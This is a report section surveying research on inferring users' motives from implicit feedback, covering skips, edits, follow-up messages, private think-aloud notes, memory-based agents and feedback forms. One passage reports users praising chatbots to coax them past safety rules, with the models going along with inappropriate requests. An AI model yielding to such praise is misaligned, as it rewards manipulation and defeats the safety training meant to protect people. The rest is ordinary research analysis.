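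Choi and Kim let the number of intentions grow with the data. Before their method uses a sequence's contents, the chance that the sequence belongs to an existing intention is proportional to the number of sequences already assigned to that intention. The chance that it starts a new intention is proportional to α, a number the designer chooses. With 99 other sequences and α set to 1, the chance of a new intention is 1 in 100. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea with neural networks, which can represent more complicated rewards. The designer no longer fixes the number of intentions but still influences it through α.

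All of these methods except Zhu and colleagues' assume that a person keeps the same intention throughout a sequence. But someone editing a report may correct a few errors and then start cutting to fit the page limit. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by estimating the chance of switching from one intention to another at each step. They applied their method to thirsty mice in a maze with water at one location. A model with two intentions best balanced fit to the data against simplicity. In one, the mice headed for the water, and in the other, which became more common over time, they returned to the entrance and stayed there.

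The researchers called these intentions "thirsty" and "tired". They had good reason for the first name because the mice had been short of water. The second is more of a guess, since a mouse that has drunk enough may have no reason to stay. In another experiment, the data supported either two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because it made more biological sense. A software company would face the same choices. The procedure might group together sessions in which users delete long paragraphs, but somebody would still have to find out whether those users had a page limit or disliked long paragraphs.

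*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (2017) applied IRL to logs from real users of a cultural heritage institution and found different reward functions for different groups.

### Predicting from skips without explaining them

Many recommender systems don't model motives. They take a list of a user's recent actions and predict whether the user will click on the next item. These lists have usually contained only positive actions, such as clicks and purchases. In *Beyond Positive Signals*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) replaced half of each list with recent skips and other signs of low engagement. They labelled each item as positive or negative, but didn't include the user's reason for the action.

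This improved predictions in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. On one video dataset, accuracy rose from 0.846 to 0.885 for a model called OneTrans. A simple positive or negative label produced most of the gain. A refinement made the effect of each skip depend on the item the system was considering, so skipping a pair of boots could count for more when that item was also a pair of boots.

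The skips contained information. When the researchers assigned the positive and negative labels at random, the models did worse than with no skips at all. Recent skips were more useful than older ones, but this doesn't show that people disliked what they skipped, because recent skips would also be more useful if people were bored with a subject or in a hurry.

In the same video dataset, the researchers labeled a video positive only if someone watched it for at least twice its length, so a video watched once to the end apparently got a negative label. The labels are fine for predicting which videos people will replay, but it would be a serious mistake to read the negative ones as signs of dislike.

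Explicit rejections are easier to interpret, but what people reject next depends heavily on what the site still shows them. *CoNRec* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied "not interested" clicks on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The next item a user rejected came from the category they disliked most only 7 percent of the time, because Taobao had already stopped showing them many such items. The figure rose to 18 percent when the researchers included everything the user rejected over the following seven days, and to 48 percent for the user's four most disliked categories. They therefore trained their model to predict a week of rejections instead of the next one.

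They also found that giving an existing model the user's clicks and purchases as well as their rejections reduced its success at predicting rejections by 45 percent. The researchers think the positive actions, which were far more numerous, led the model to learn less from the rejections. Cheng and colleagues avoided such an imbalance by fixing the share of each list that was negative, though they were predicting clicks rather than rejections.

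How a music service should respond to a skipped song depends on why the listener skipped it. If they have heard it too often, the service should bring it back in a few months, but if they dislike it, the service should stop playing it. A sequence model could learn this difference from listeners who returned to a song after a break. But if the service permanently removes every song that someone skips, as Taobao tends to do with rejected items, the log will contain very few such returns.

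## Reading edits and follow-up messages

Edits and follow-up messages give a designer more evidence of a user's motives than a log of skipped songs, which contains no words and leaves the designer to guess from timing and circumstances. If a user changes "Hey Priya!" to "Dear Dr Shah" in an email that an assistant drafted, the log records both the wording they rejected and the wording they wanted. If they reply "too long", they have stated a motive. Companies can now use language models to analyze millions of such texts, which would have been too expensive to do with human readers.

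An edit may not show why the user made it. A user who cuts a report from 900 words to 600 may like short reports or may have a page limit, and the edited report looks the same either way.

### From an edit to a preference in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a way to turn a user's edits into a written description of what the user wants. They call the general set-up PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. In PRELUDE, the assistant writes something and the user edits it before using it. Each round is scored by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words that language models process) that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the assistant's version into the user's. The aim is to keep the total edit distance over many rounds as low as possible.

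Suppose a user asks for an email to a friend who has invited them to dinner. CIPHER works like this:

1. It converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their content, and uses this to find the most similar requests in the user's history.
2. It looks up the preference stored with each of those requests, such as "informal" or "short, no closing", and has a language model combine them into one description.
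3. It adds the description to the prompt, and the model writes the email.
4. The user edits the email, and CIPHER calculates the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a set threshold, a language model compares the two versions and writes down the preference that best explains the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description from step 2.
6. It stores the result with the request, ready for the next similar one.

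The threshold is there because a language model given two nearly identical texts would infer that the user had no preferences, when in fact the assistant had already satisfied them.

Because CIPHER never retrains the language model, it needs much less computation than training a separate model for every user, and it doesn't undo the original model's safety testing. It also produces a description that the user can read and correct, unlike the scores inside most recommender systems. It looks up preferences by context, so it can handle someone who writes casually to friends and formally to colleagues.

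The main weakness is PRELUDE's assumption that a hidden preference drives all of the user's edits. When a user trims a report to fit a page limit, CIPHER is likely to store something like "prefers concise reports" and apply it to the next report, which may have no limit. If the user doesn't notice what the shorter draft leaves out and so doesn't edit it, step 5 counts that as confirmation and stores the mistaken preference a second time.

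Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much an edit mattered. Replacing "may" with "must" in a contract changes one token, while turning a paragraph into bullet points changes dozens. A threshold that filters out trivial edits will also filter out the change to "must".

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of document. For example, it preferred news stories retold playfully for young children and Wikipedia pages reduced to bullet points. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit a response, it always changed something, even if the response already matched the preference, so they had it first decide whether any edits were needed.

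CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the other methods on both tasks, and the preferences it inferred resembled the simulated user's hidden style preferences. But the simulated user edited only to satisfy those preferences, never because of a page limit or a change of plan, so the test measures how well CIPHER recovers a preference when nothing else could have caused the edit.

### Three ways to train on an edit

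A company can also use edits to retrain the model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of training data:

| Use of the edit | What the model learns | When their theory favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | To write the edited version | Users' edits come close to the text they ideally want |
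| Preference | To favour the edited version over the original | Edits improve the text but leave faults in it |
| Cost | To write responses that a second model predicts will need little editing | The amount of editing follows a simple pattern |

The preference version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

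Their theory needs an assumption about how people edit, which plays the same part as noisy-rational choice does elsewhere. For any two texts A and B that answer the same request:

(chance of editing A into B) / (chance of editing B into A) = (ideal chance of B) / (ideal chance of A)

The "ideal chance" of a text is how often the best possible assistant for this user would write it. If that assistant would write B three times as often as A, users should change A into B three times as often as they change B into A. A page limit can break this rule. Users with a limit often cut a full paragraph down to a thin one and hardly ever do the reverse, even if they would prefer the full one when there is room. The rule would hold only if the recorded context included the limit.

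The experiments reused Gao and colleagues' tasks with two simulated users. The thorough user edited each response to satisfy every preference on its list, while the partial user edited for only some of them each time. The researchers trained models on each user's edits and tested them all on new tasks with the thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance as a share of the response's length, so 0.50 means roughly one change for every two words.

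| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstration | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, learning to copy a thorough editor cut the editing almost in half, but learning to copy a partial editor barely reduced it. The partial editor's finished texts still contained faults, and a model that treats them as demonstrations learns the faults along with the improvements. Real users surely leave things they dislike when fixing them isn't worth the trouble, so leaving text unchanged is weak evidence that they approve of it.

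Preference training did better with the partial editor, as the theory predicts, but with the thorough editor's summaries it left the model worse than it was without training. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring, but it suggests that the training was unstable.

The method in the bottom row tries all three trained models and gradually shifts toward the one whose output needs the least editing. It didn't come first in any column, but it was never more than about 0.08 behind the best, so it is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know how thoroughly its users edit.

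Misra and colleagues analysed the cost version in theory but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement. The general pattern held when a different language model simulated the user. Both simulated users still edited only for style, and the researchers list a study with people as future work.

### Turning edits into rules the user can see

The motive hardly matters for some edits. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an assistant that organises university seminars by emailing speakers and filling dates. In the paper's walkthrough, an organiser, Lee, corrects the date format in one email, and the assistant uses Lee's format in the next. The assistant should do this whether Lee finds the format clearer or is just following the department's custom.

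A later decision in the walkthrough is harder to generalise. A professor asks to speak over Zoom, which none of the assistant's rules cover, so the assistant asks Lee. Lee types "Zoom is allowed." The assistant then adds a general rule allowing Zoom, which it would also apply to a student who asked. But Lee may have been making an exception for a professor who is hard to book. How widely the rule should apply depends on Lee's reason, which isn't in the log.

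The rules are in plain English and stay on the screen, so Lee can narrow this rule before it causes trouble. In a two-day lab study with ten people, participants became more comfortable handing work to the assistant but still wanted control over unusual cases.

### Classifying what users type next

Most chatbot users can't edit responses directly, so they type another message. Liu and colleagues studied these messages in two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly comparing chatbots by questioning two at a time, while WildChat users were using a free version of ChatGPT for their own tasks.

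The researchers sorted the messages using an existing scheme with one positive type, praise, and four negative types: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for something the response left out. They call all of this implicit feedback. Under this report's definitions, however, "that's wrong" is explicit because the user means to tell the system something, while a reworded request is implicit.

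They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, do the same. They also gave it an easier test, using short extracts that always ended in a message with feedback. The table shows how often the model agreed with the human labels.

| Question | Extracts that end in feedback | Full conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message contain feedback? | 81% | 42% |
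| Is it positive, negative or neither? | 60% | 55% |
| Which of the six labels fits? | 47% | 49% |

On full conversations, the model found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Human labelers marked most of the follow-up messages as containing feedback, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored higher than the 42 percent in the top row.

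A current model would probably do much better, but the task isn't easy for people either. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the six labels was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The researchers count the first half as positive and the second as negative, but the user may have wanted the remaining steps because the first 17 were good.

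Praise is also a risky signal. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and the researchers read examples in which users praised the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many users praised the chatbot to encourage it to break its safety rules. A company that trained its model to repeat whatever drew praise would be rewarding some of the behaviour its safety training is meant to prevent.

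The requests that led to praise were, on average, the best written in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS. The WildChat result is perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a hard question. Praise can therefore mean different things on two websites, depending on what people came to do.

### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or after reading the complaint as well. For comparison, it also rewrote responses from random conversations. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. MT-Bench consists of short questions that researchers wrote, and WildBench of longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

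| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random responses, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on short questions but the worst of the three rewriting methods on complex ones. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS conversations had the same effect on WildBench, but with that data the complaints improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

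The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to satisfy unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. If one user asks for a summary and then complains that it isn't funny, the training data would pair a plain request for a summary with a joke-filled summary, and the next person who asks may not want jokes. In LMSYS, an automatic judge that saw only the original request preferred the version written with the complaint over the version written without it 19 percent of the time. When the judge also saw the complaint, the figure rose to 48 percent. The rewrites seem to have suited the person who complained better than they suited the request in general.

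*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used complaints mainly to identify responses to avoid. It started with 88,920 WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' satisfaction, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. About 12 percent contained dissatisfaction and 5 percent satisfaction. For each response that a user complained about, the model in training wrote a new one after reading the complaint. DPO then trained the model to prefer its new response to the old one, and the cycle repeated.

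The WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and from 55.1 to 58.4 for one with 14 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, the larger model's win rate rose from 37 to 49 percent, but only from 44 to 45 percent after an adjustment for response length, so most of that gain seems to come from longer responses.

Wang and colleagues also tried training models to imitate the responses that satisfied users. Two rounds of this lowered the smaller model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9. They think the score fell because the set of satisfying responses stayed fixed while the model changed. Another reason may be that the responses came from an early ChatGPT, and a response that satisfied a user in 2023 could easily be worse than what a newer model writes on its own.

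By the same logic, training a newer model to avoid an early ChatGPT's responses might help even if nobody had complained about them. A good control would be to replace the criticised responses with random WildChat responses, particularly as Liu and colleagues got better results on WildBench with random conversations than with complaints.

### What users thought but didn't type

All of these methods depend on users typing their objections. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down what they were thinking as well. They recruited 1,058 paid participants through Prolific. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models, without knowing which. As they chatted, participants noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the responses. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174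 notes, which the models never saw.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. They have little experience of foreign travel and are anxious about it, but this appears only in the private note. The model replies with a standard checklist. The user privately finds it generic and notices that it leaves out the conference they are travelling to, but they just ask for a structured breakdown in their next message. To someone reading only the transcript, the checklist looks like a good first step.

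The researchers had a language model score how much of each note the user's message covered, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Scores averaged 3.22 for notes about the user's reasons for the message and 2.00 for notes about their reaction to the previous response, so the messages contained part of why people were asking but very little of what they thought of the last answer.

They then asked three of the strongest models available in early 2026 to guess the notes from the conversation. For reactions, the models could also read the user's next message if there was one. A language model scored the guesses on the same kind of scale:

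| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

A score of 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. Stronger models have appeared since and may guess better, but part of the difficulty is that several different thoughts could have led to the same message. The scores also measure similarity of meaning, so a model could correctly judge that the user was pleased and still score badly by giving the wrong reason. The reason matters most for a system that has to decide what to change.

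About 72 percent of the reactions were approving and 3 percent partly so. The rest were objections to a response's relevance (12 percent), style (6 percent) or scope (6 percent). Yet users reworded or retried a request in only about 3 percent of their messages and asked for a variation in another 2 percent. They mostly kept building on the previous response, whether or not they approved of it. Continuing a conversation is therefore poor evidence of satisfaction, and a system that detected only repeated requests would miss most of the objections.

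The private notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Satisfaction is even easier to miss in messages. GPT-4 found more than twice as many dissatisfied conversations as satisfied ones in WildChat, whereas in these notes approval outnumbered objections by about three to one. Better models probably account for some of the difference, but people also have more reason to type when something is wrong. A company that estimated satisfaction from messages alone could conclude that its users were far less happy than they are, while still missing half of their complaints.

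The notes, which recorded people's private reasons and reactions, also helped models predict their next messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, the predictions' average similarity to the real messages was 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 with the notes added. Even with the notes, the next message was still fairly hard to predict.

Finally, the researchers used the notes for training. They found responses that users were unhappy with, had a model rewrite them, and used DPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites. They measured the result on Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, and adjusted the scores for style:

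| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Rewrites based on WildChat messages | 41.5% |
| Rewrites based on messages in the new conversations | 43.6% |
| Rewrites based on private notes | 48.1% |

Training on the notes worked best, but training on ordinary messages produced about four-fifths as much improvement, and the notes supplied more than twice as many examples. The number of examples can't fully explain the results, since the WildChat set was larger than the set of new messages and did slightly worse. Training on a random 450 of the note-based rewrites would show whether each note is more informative than a message or whether the notes helped more only because there were more of them. Arena-Hard doesn't test whether a model satisfies the people who wrote the notes, so the result is weak evidence about personalisation.

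Jin and colleagues acknowledge that asking people for their thoughts may change those thoughts. Someone who knows they will have to write down a reaction may form a sharper opinion, which could inflate the 1,000 figure. People can also report only the thoughts they are aware of. The participants were mostly young, educated and frequent users of AI, and they were doing short tasks for pay. Few would have had a boss waiting for the document or a page limit to meet, so such motives are probably rarer in these data than in ordinary use.

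A small sample of users' notes about what they were thinking could be used to check a program that interprets their messages, much as the anchor button on Twitter helped to calibrate other actions. No company could ask all its users to write such notes.

### Written descriptions and click histories

A system can also ask users to describe their tastes instead of inferring them from actions. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), 153 people wrote short descriptions of the films they liked and disliked, and also named five films of each kind. The descriptions took a median of 67 seconds for likes and 38 for dislikes, while each list took almost three minutes. Recommendations based on the descriptions were still about as good as those based on the lists.

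Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written profiles with records of what people had interacted with. For people with little history, predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar records liked. Text remained competitive as the records grew, and combining the two worked best. A written description is therefore most useful to a service that knows almost nothing about the user, but it still adds something later, so the number of clicks it can replace isn't fixed.

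A profile in words isn't always better evidence than clicks. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that most researchers in this area have extracted the text from reviews or had a language model write it from users' past behaviour, rather than asking users to write it themselves. If someone falls asleep with crime dramas playing, a profile based on their viewing history may therefore wrongly say they love the genre.

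Users' own descriptions of their preferences can be incomplete too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined 698 news readers who had stated their preferences. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked most was one they had named, but their stated preferences missed much of the variety in what they read.

With AI assistants, self-descriptions have so far been less useful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that neither people's written descriptions of themselves nor their written wishes for how an AI should behave clearly improved predictions of which AI responses they would reward. Perhaps people describe their taste in films better because they have spent years watching them and learning what they like and what to call it. Long and colleagues observe that users of an AI agent often don't know what they want until they see it act. Someone may only discover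 that they dislike bullet points when an assistant fills their report with them.

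## Deciding whether to adapt, ask or wait

An assistant that suspects a user dislikes bullet points can stop using them, ask the user, or wait to see whether the user deletes more of them. The best choice depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much the user minds being asked.

### What a wrong guess costs

With the invented figures used earlier, deleting the assistant's paragraph raised the chance that the user disliked it to 58 percent. Suppose the assistant is about to write a similar paragraph for another report and could write it differently. If the user disliked the first paragraph, the change is worth 1. If they were happy with it, the change costs 2, because the assistant has spoiled something that worked. Then:

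Value of adapting = 0.578 × 1 − 0.422 × 2 ≈ −0.27

With these stakes, adapting is worthwhile only if the chance of dislike is above two-thirds, so the assistant should not change how it writes, even though the user probably disliked the paragraph.

A truthful answer from the user would let the assistant adapt only when the user disliked the paragraph. That gains 1 with a probability of 0.58 and loses nothing otherwise, so asking is worth 0.58 minus the loss from interrupting the user. The table repeats the calculation for other evidence, and its last column shows how large that loss can be before asking becomes worse than the best alternative.

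| What the log shows | Chance of dislike | Value of adapting | Value of asking, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, then deleted | 0.10 | −1.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deleted | 0.58 | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Deleted without copying | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Overwhelming evidence of dislike | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

When the chance of dislike is 0.77, adapting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still unless the penalty for interrupting is more than 0.47. Asking is most useful when the chance of dislike is near two-thirds, because the assistant is then least sure whether to adapt.

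Real answers are less useful than this. If users give the wrong answer one time in ten, asking after a deletion is worth 0.44 instead of 0.58. Unanswered questions are a bigger problem. Only 4.5 percent of Spotify users answered the survey about why they had opened the home screen. At that response rate, a question would be worth about 0.03, and it would still interrupt everyone who ignored it.

An assistant may be able to use an answer more than once. If the user says they dislike the chatty style in all their reports, and then writes 20 more, the answer is worth about 12. An assistant should therefore be more willing to ask about lasting preferences than about a single paragraph.

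### Waiting for more evidence

Suppose the user will write one more report before the one that matters, and the question is whether they dislike the assistant's style in general. There is a 57 percent chance that they will delete the next paragraph too. If they do, the chance that they dislike the style rises to 81 percent, and adapting would be worth 0.44. If they keep the paragraph, the chance falls to 27 percent and the assistant should change nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.57 × 0.44, or about 0.25. This is better than adapting now, and it doesn't interrupt the user. Asking is better than waiting if the interruption reduces its value by less than about 0.33.

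If the user has the same page limit every month, however, the deletions aren't separate evidence, and waiting won't help.

A common way to keep track of repeated actions is a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate of an action is. It has two parameters, α and β. For songs, each play adds 1 to α and each skip adds 1 to β, and the estimated chance that the listener will play the song next time is α / (α + β). Starting with both parameters at 1 treats every rate as equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After eight plays and two skips:

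Estimated chance of a play = (1 + 8) / (1 + 8 + 1 + 2) = 9 / 12 = 0.75

After only ten observations, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.94. With 80 plays and 20 skips, the range would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.87.

More data can still leave the next action unpredictable. If someone has played a song 50 times and skipped it 50 times, we can be fairly sure their play rate is close to 0.5, but we can't predict what they will do next. The counts also ignore order. A listener who skipped a song twice and then played it eight times gets the same estimate, 0.75, as one who played it eight times and then skipped it twice, though the first may have grown to like it and the second may be tired of it.

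Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, examined this problem at the music service Deezer, using about 11 million interactions between 40,600 listeners and 12,500 songs. They counted anything under 30 seconds as a skip. They fitted a Beta distribution to each number of previous plays rather than to each listener. For example, they grouped all listeners who had played a song five times and checked whether each one played or skipped it the next time it came up.

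After the first listen, the chance of a play rose with familiarity, peaked at around ten plays, and then fell. This contradicts the usual assumption, built into Hu and colleagues' television recommender, that each repetition is a stronger sign of liking. A listener may still be getting to know a song after three plays and may be tired of it after 40. The fall may understate boredom, because people who stopped playing a song are missing from the later counts.

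Listeners were also especially likely to play a song through if they had last heard it a few minutes earlier, presumably because they had it on repeat, or about 24 hours earlier, as part of a daily routine.

Sguerra and colleagues then used these patterns to decide how much each interaction should count in a recommender. They fitted a Beta distribution to each combination of play count and time since the last play, and gave interactions more weight where people usually kept listening. Some versions also gave less weight where data were scarce. To test the recommender, they hid two songs that each listener later discovered and checked whether the top ten suggestions included them.

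| Data | Best weighting based on play counts | Best new weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 2.39% of hidden songs found | 2.47% |
| Last.fm | 3.43% | 3.51% |

In both cases the recommender found about eight more songs in every 10,000. These gains are too consistent to be chance, but very small. The new weighting that did best on Deezer did worse on Last.fm than one of the old ones. The gains may be small partly because most listeners in the data played a typical song only once, which leaves no repetition to learn from.

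The weights describe an average listener, so the method gives little weight to a devoted fan's fiftieth play of a song they still love. Sguerra and colleagues suggest grouping similar listeners and fitting the model to each group.

### Keeping what recurs across conversations

Conversations with an assistant seldom repeat exactly as songs do, but users may ask for the same kind of change in different words. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, describe a way to extract that recurring request without putting it into words. It uses the long list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes a response:

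1. In each past conversation, record these numbers for the model's first response and for its response after the user's feedback.
2. Subtract the first list from the second to get the change that the feedback produced.
3. Average the changes across all the user's conversations.
4. When the user asks something new, add a small multiple of this average to the model's internal numbers as it writes.

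Suppose, to simplify, that each change has only two numbers, one for length and one for something specific to the topic. Three conversations might produce the changes (−3, 4), (−2, −5) and (−4, 1). Their average is (−3, 0), so the topic-specific changes cancel out and the wish for shorter responses remains.

The method would distinguish a lasting preference from a single correction or change of plan. But, like CIPHER, it would wrongly infer a preference for short text when a user regularly has to meet a page limit.

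Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users. A language model played each user, working from a real person's public LinkedIn profile, and had 60 conversations with each of two assistant models. Another model, given the same profile, then compared responses on ten new topics without being told which method had produced them. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the smaller assistant's rating from 1364 to 1605 and the larger one's from 1342 to 1592. On the usual scale, gaps of that size mean winning about four comparisons in five.

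Adding almost any numbers to a model's internal state will change what it writes, so the researchers ran two controls. In one, they reversed the direction of the change, and the correct direction did better in every version they tested, by up to 282 points. In the other, they steered the assistant with a different user's average. For five target users, the right user's average beat other users' averages by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one.

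These gaps are much smaller than the gain of around 240 to 250 points over no steering. The ratings come from different sets of comparisons, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from something most of the simulated users wanted. A company could provide that to everyone without learning about individuals.

The profiles listed people's jobs and education but not how they like an assistant to write. The language model playing the user had to invent those preferences, and the judge had to guess them from the same profile. The test therefore shows that two models drew similar conclusions from a profile, but the person it described might have disagreed with both. UPSHIFT also produces only one average per user, so it would work poorly for someone who wants formal emails to clients and casual ones to friends.

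### Learning when to ask

Some people want an assistant to check before it sends a message, while others find such questions annoying. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn such preferences from experience. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers 14 preferences about how an agent should behave, such as how much it does without permission, how it asks for missing information, and how often it contacts the user unprompted. Each user has separate settings for work and personal life, and five settings change over four simulated months.

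The four users are language models playing characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, under different names. They never tell the agent which setting they want, but react to what it does. After 94 ordinary sessions and five events that change the user's mind, the researchers tested whether the agent chose the right setting. Four language models took turns as the agent, with different kinds of memory:

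| Memory | Right setting chosen | Right in both work and personal life, where these differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search past sessions | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes that the agent reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | about 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2 percent of the time, so most of the agents learned almost nothing from months of experience about how their users wanted to be treated. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent, and all the memory systems had stored the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to make contact, one of the search systems returned the reminder without the objection, and the other two returned unrelated events. With all three, the agent chose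 to make contact often. Searching by topic finds what happened in earlier sessions but often misses how the user felt about the agent's behaviour.

The file of notes helped more, but the agents applied its rules too widely. One user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and three of the four agents then handled work tasks that way too, although the user wanted related tasks grouped together at work. An assistant that asks a question once and treats the answer as permanent could make the same mistake. Of the 56 combinations of user and preference, 18 had different settings for work and personal life, but the proportion may be very different among real people because the users were four sitcom characters.

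Telling the agent the right setting didn't always produce the right behaviour either. When users wanted the agent to gather information through a series of questions, it often asked too few and guessed the rest. Li and colleagues attribute this to models' default behaviour, which memory alone doesn't override.

The benchmark doesn't show how many questions people will put up with, because no real user had to answer one. To find out, a company would have to vary how often its assistant asks and record whether people answer, ignore the question or turn the feature off. Even then, someone may ignore a question because they are busy and would have welcomed it an hour later.

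### Making the question easy to answer

Answers are more useful if the question is clear and easy to answer. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied feedback forms in a project with eBay, described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 products with AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. They also had 24 eBay employees assess some of the forms and watched 13 eBay users try a new form.

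Thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons were familiar and quick to use, but people disagreed about what they were rating. When a response contained both text and recommended products, some thought they were rating the products, some the whole response, and others the feature in general. Some people thought the thumbs only counted votes, so they looked elsewhere when they wanted to report something serious.

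Most participants liked having a short list of reasons to choose from after pressing a thumb, along with a box for comments. They considered eight reasons manageable. But some of the reasons didn't work as the designers intended:

| Option | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Not what I was looking for" | Several people found it vague and thought a thumbs-down already said as much |
| "Stereotyping or bias" | People who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate" |
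| "Unsafe" | People thought mainly of physical danger, not online harassment |
| "Legal or copyright issue" | People doubted that they could judge this |

More options don't necessarily produce more precise answers, since users may not divide problems the way a product team does. Most people also didn't realise they could choose several reasons, so a user who chose only one might have had other complaints. Frik and colleagues recommend merging the overlapping categories and always letting people add details in their own words.

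The participants were paid 50 dollars each and told to imagine a problem and report it. The study can therefore show where a form confuses people, but not how many would bother to fill it in.

A question about a deleted paragraph also needs options that aren't complaints. If the choices are "inaccurate", "wrong tone" and "too long", someone who deleted the paragraph after copying it into an email has no correct answer. They may close the form, or choose "too long" just to dismiss it. If they could choose "I'm finished with it" or "I needed the space", the assistant would know to change nothing. The options should match the assistant's possible next steps, because distinguishing two motives helps little if the assistant would respond to both in the same way.

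Some chatbots let users indicate why they want a new response when they request it, which avoids most of the disruption of asking a separate question. ChatGPT has offered "Add details" and "More concise" alongside "Try again", and Google's chatbot has offered shorter, longer, simpler, more casual and more professional versions of a response. Choosing "More concise" takes hardly more effort than choosing "Try again", and users have a reason to choose accurately because they immediately get the version they ask for.

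Like an edit, choosing an option such as "More concise" shows what the user wants changed this time, but not why. People may also pick the closest option when none of them fits. A user who wants fewer examples might choose "More concise" and get all the same examples in shorter sentences. An assistant can safely follow the choice at once, but before making all its responses shorter, it should ask or wait until the user makes the same choice in different settings.

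### When stated wishes and behaviour conflict

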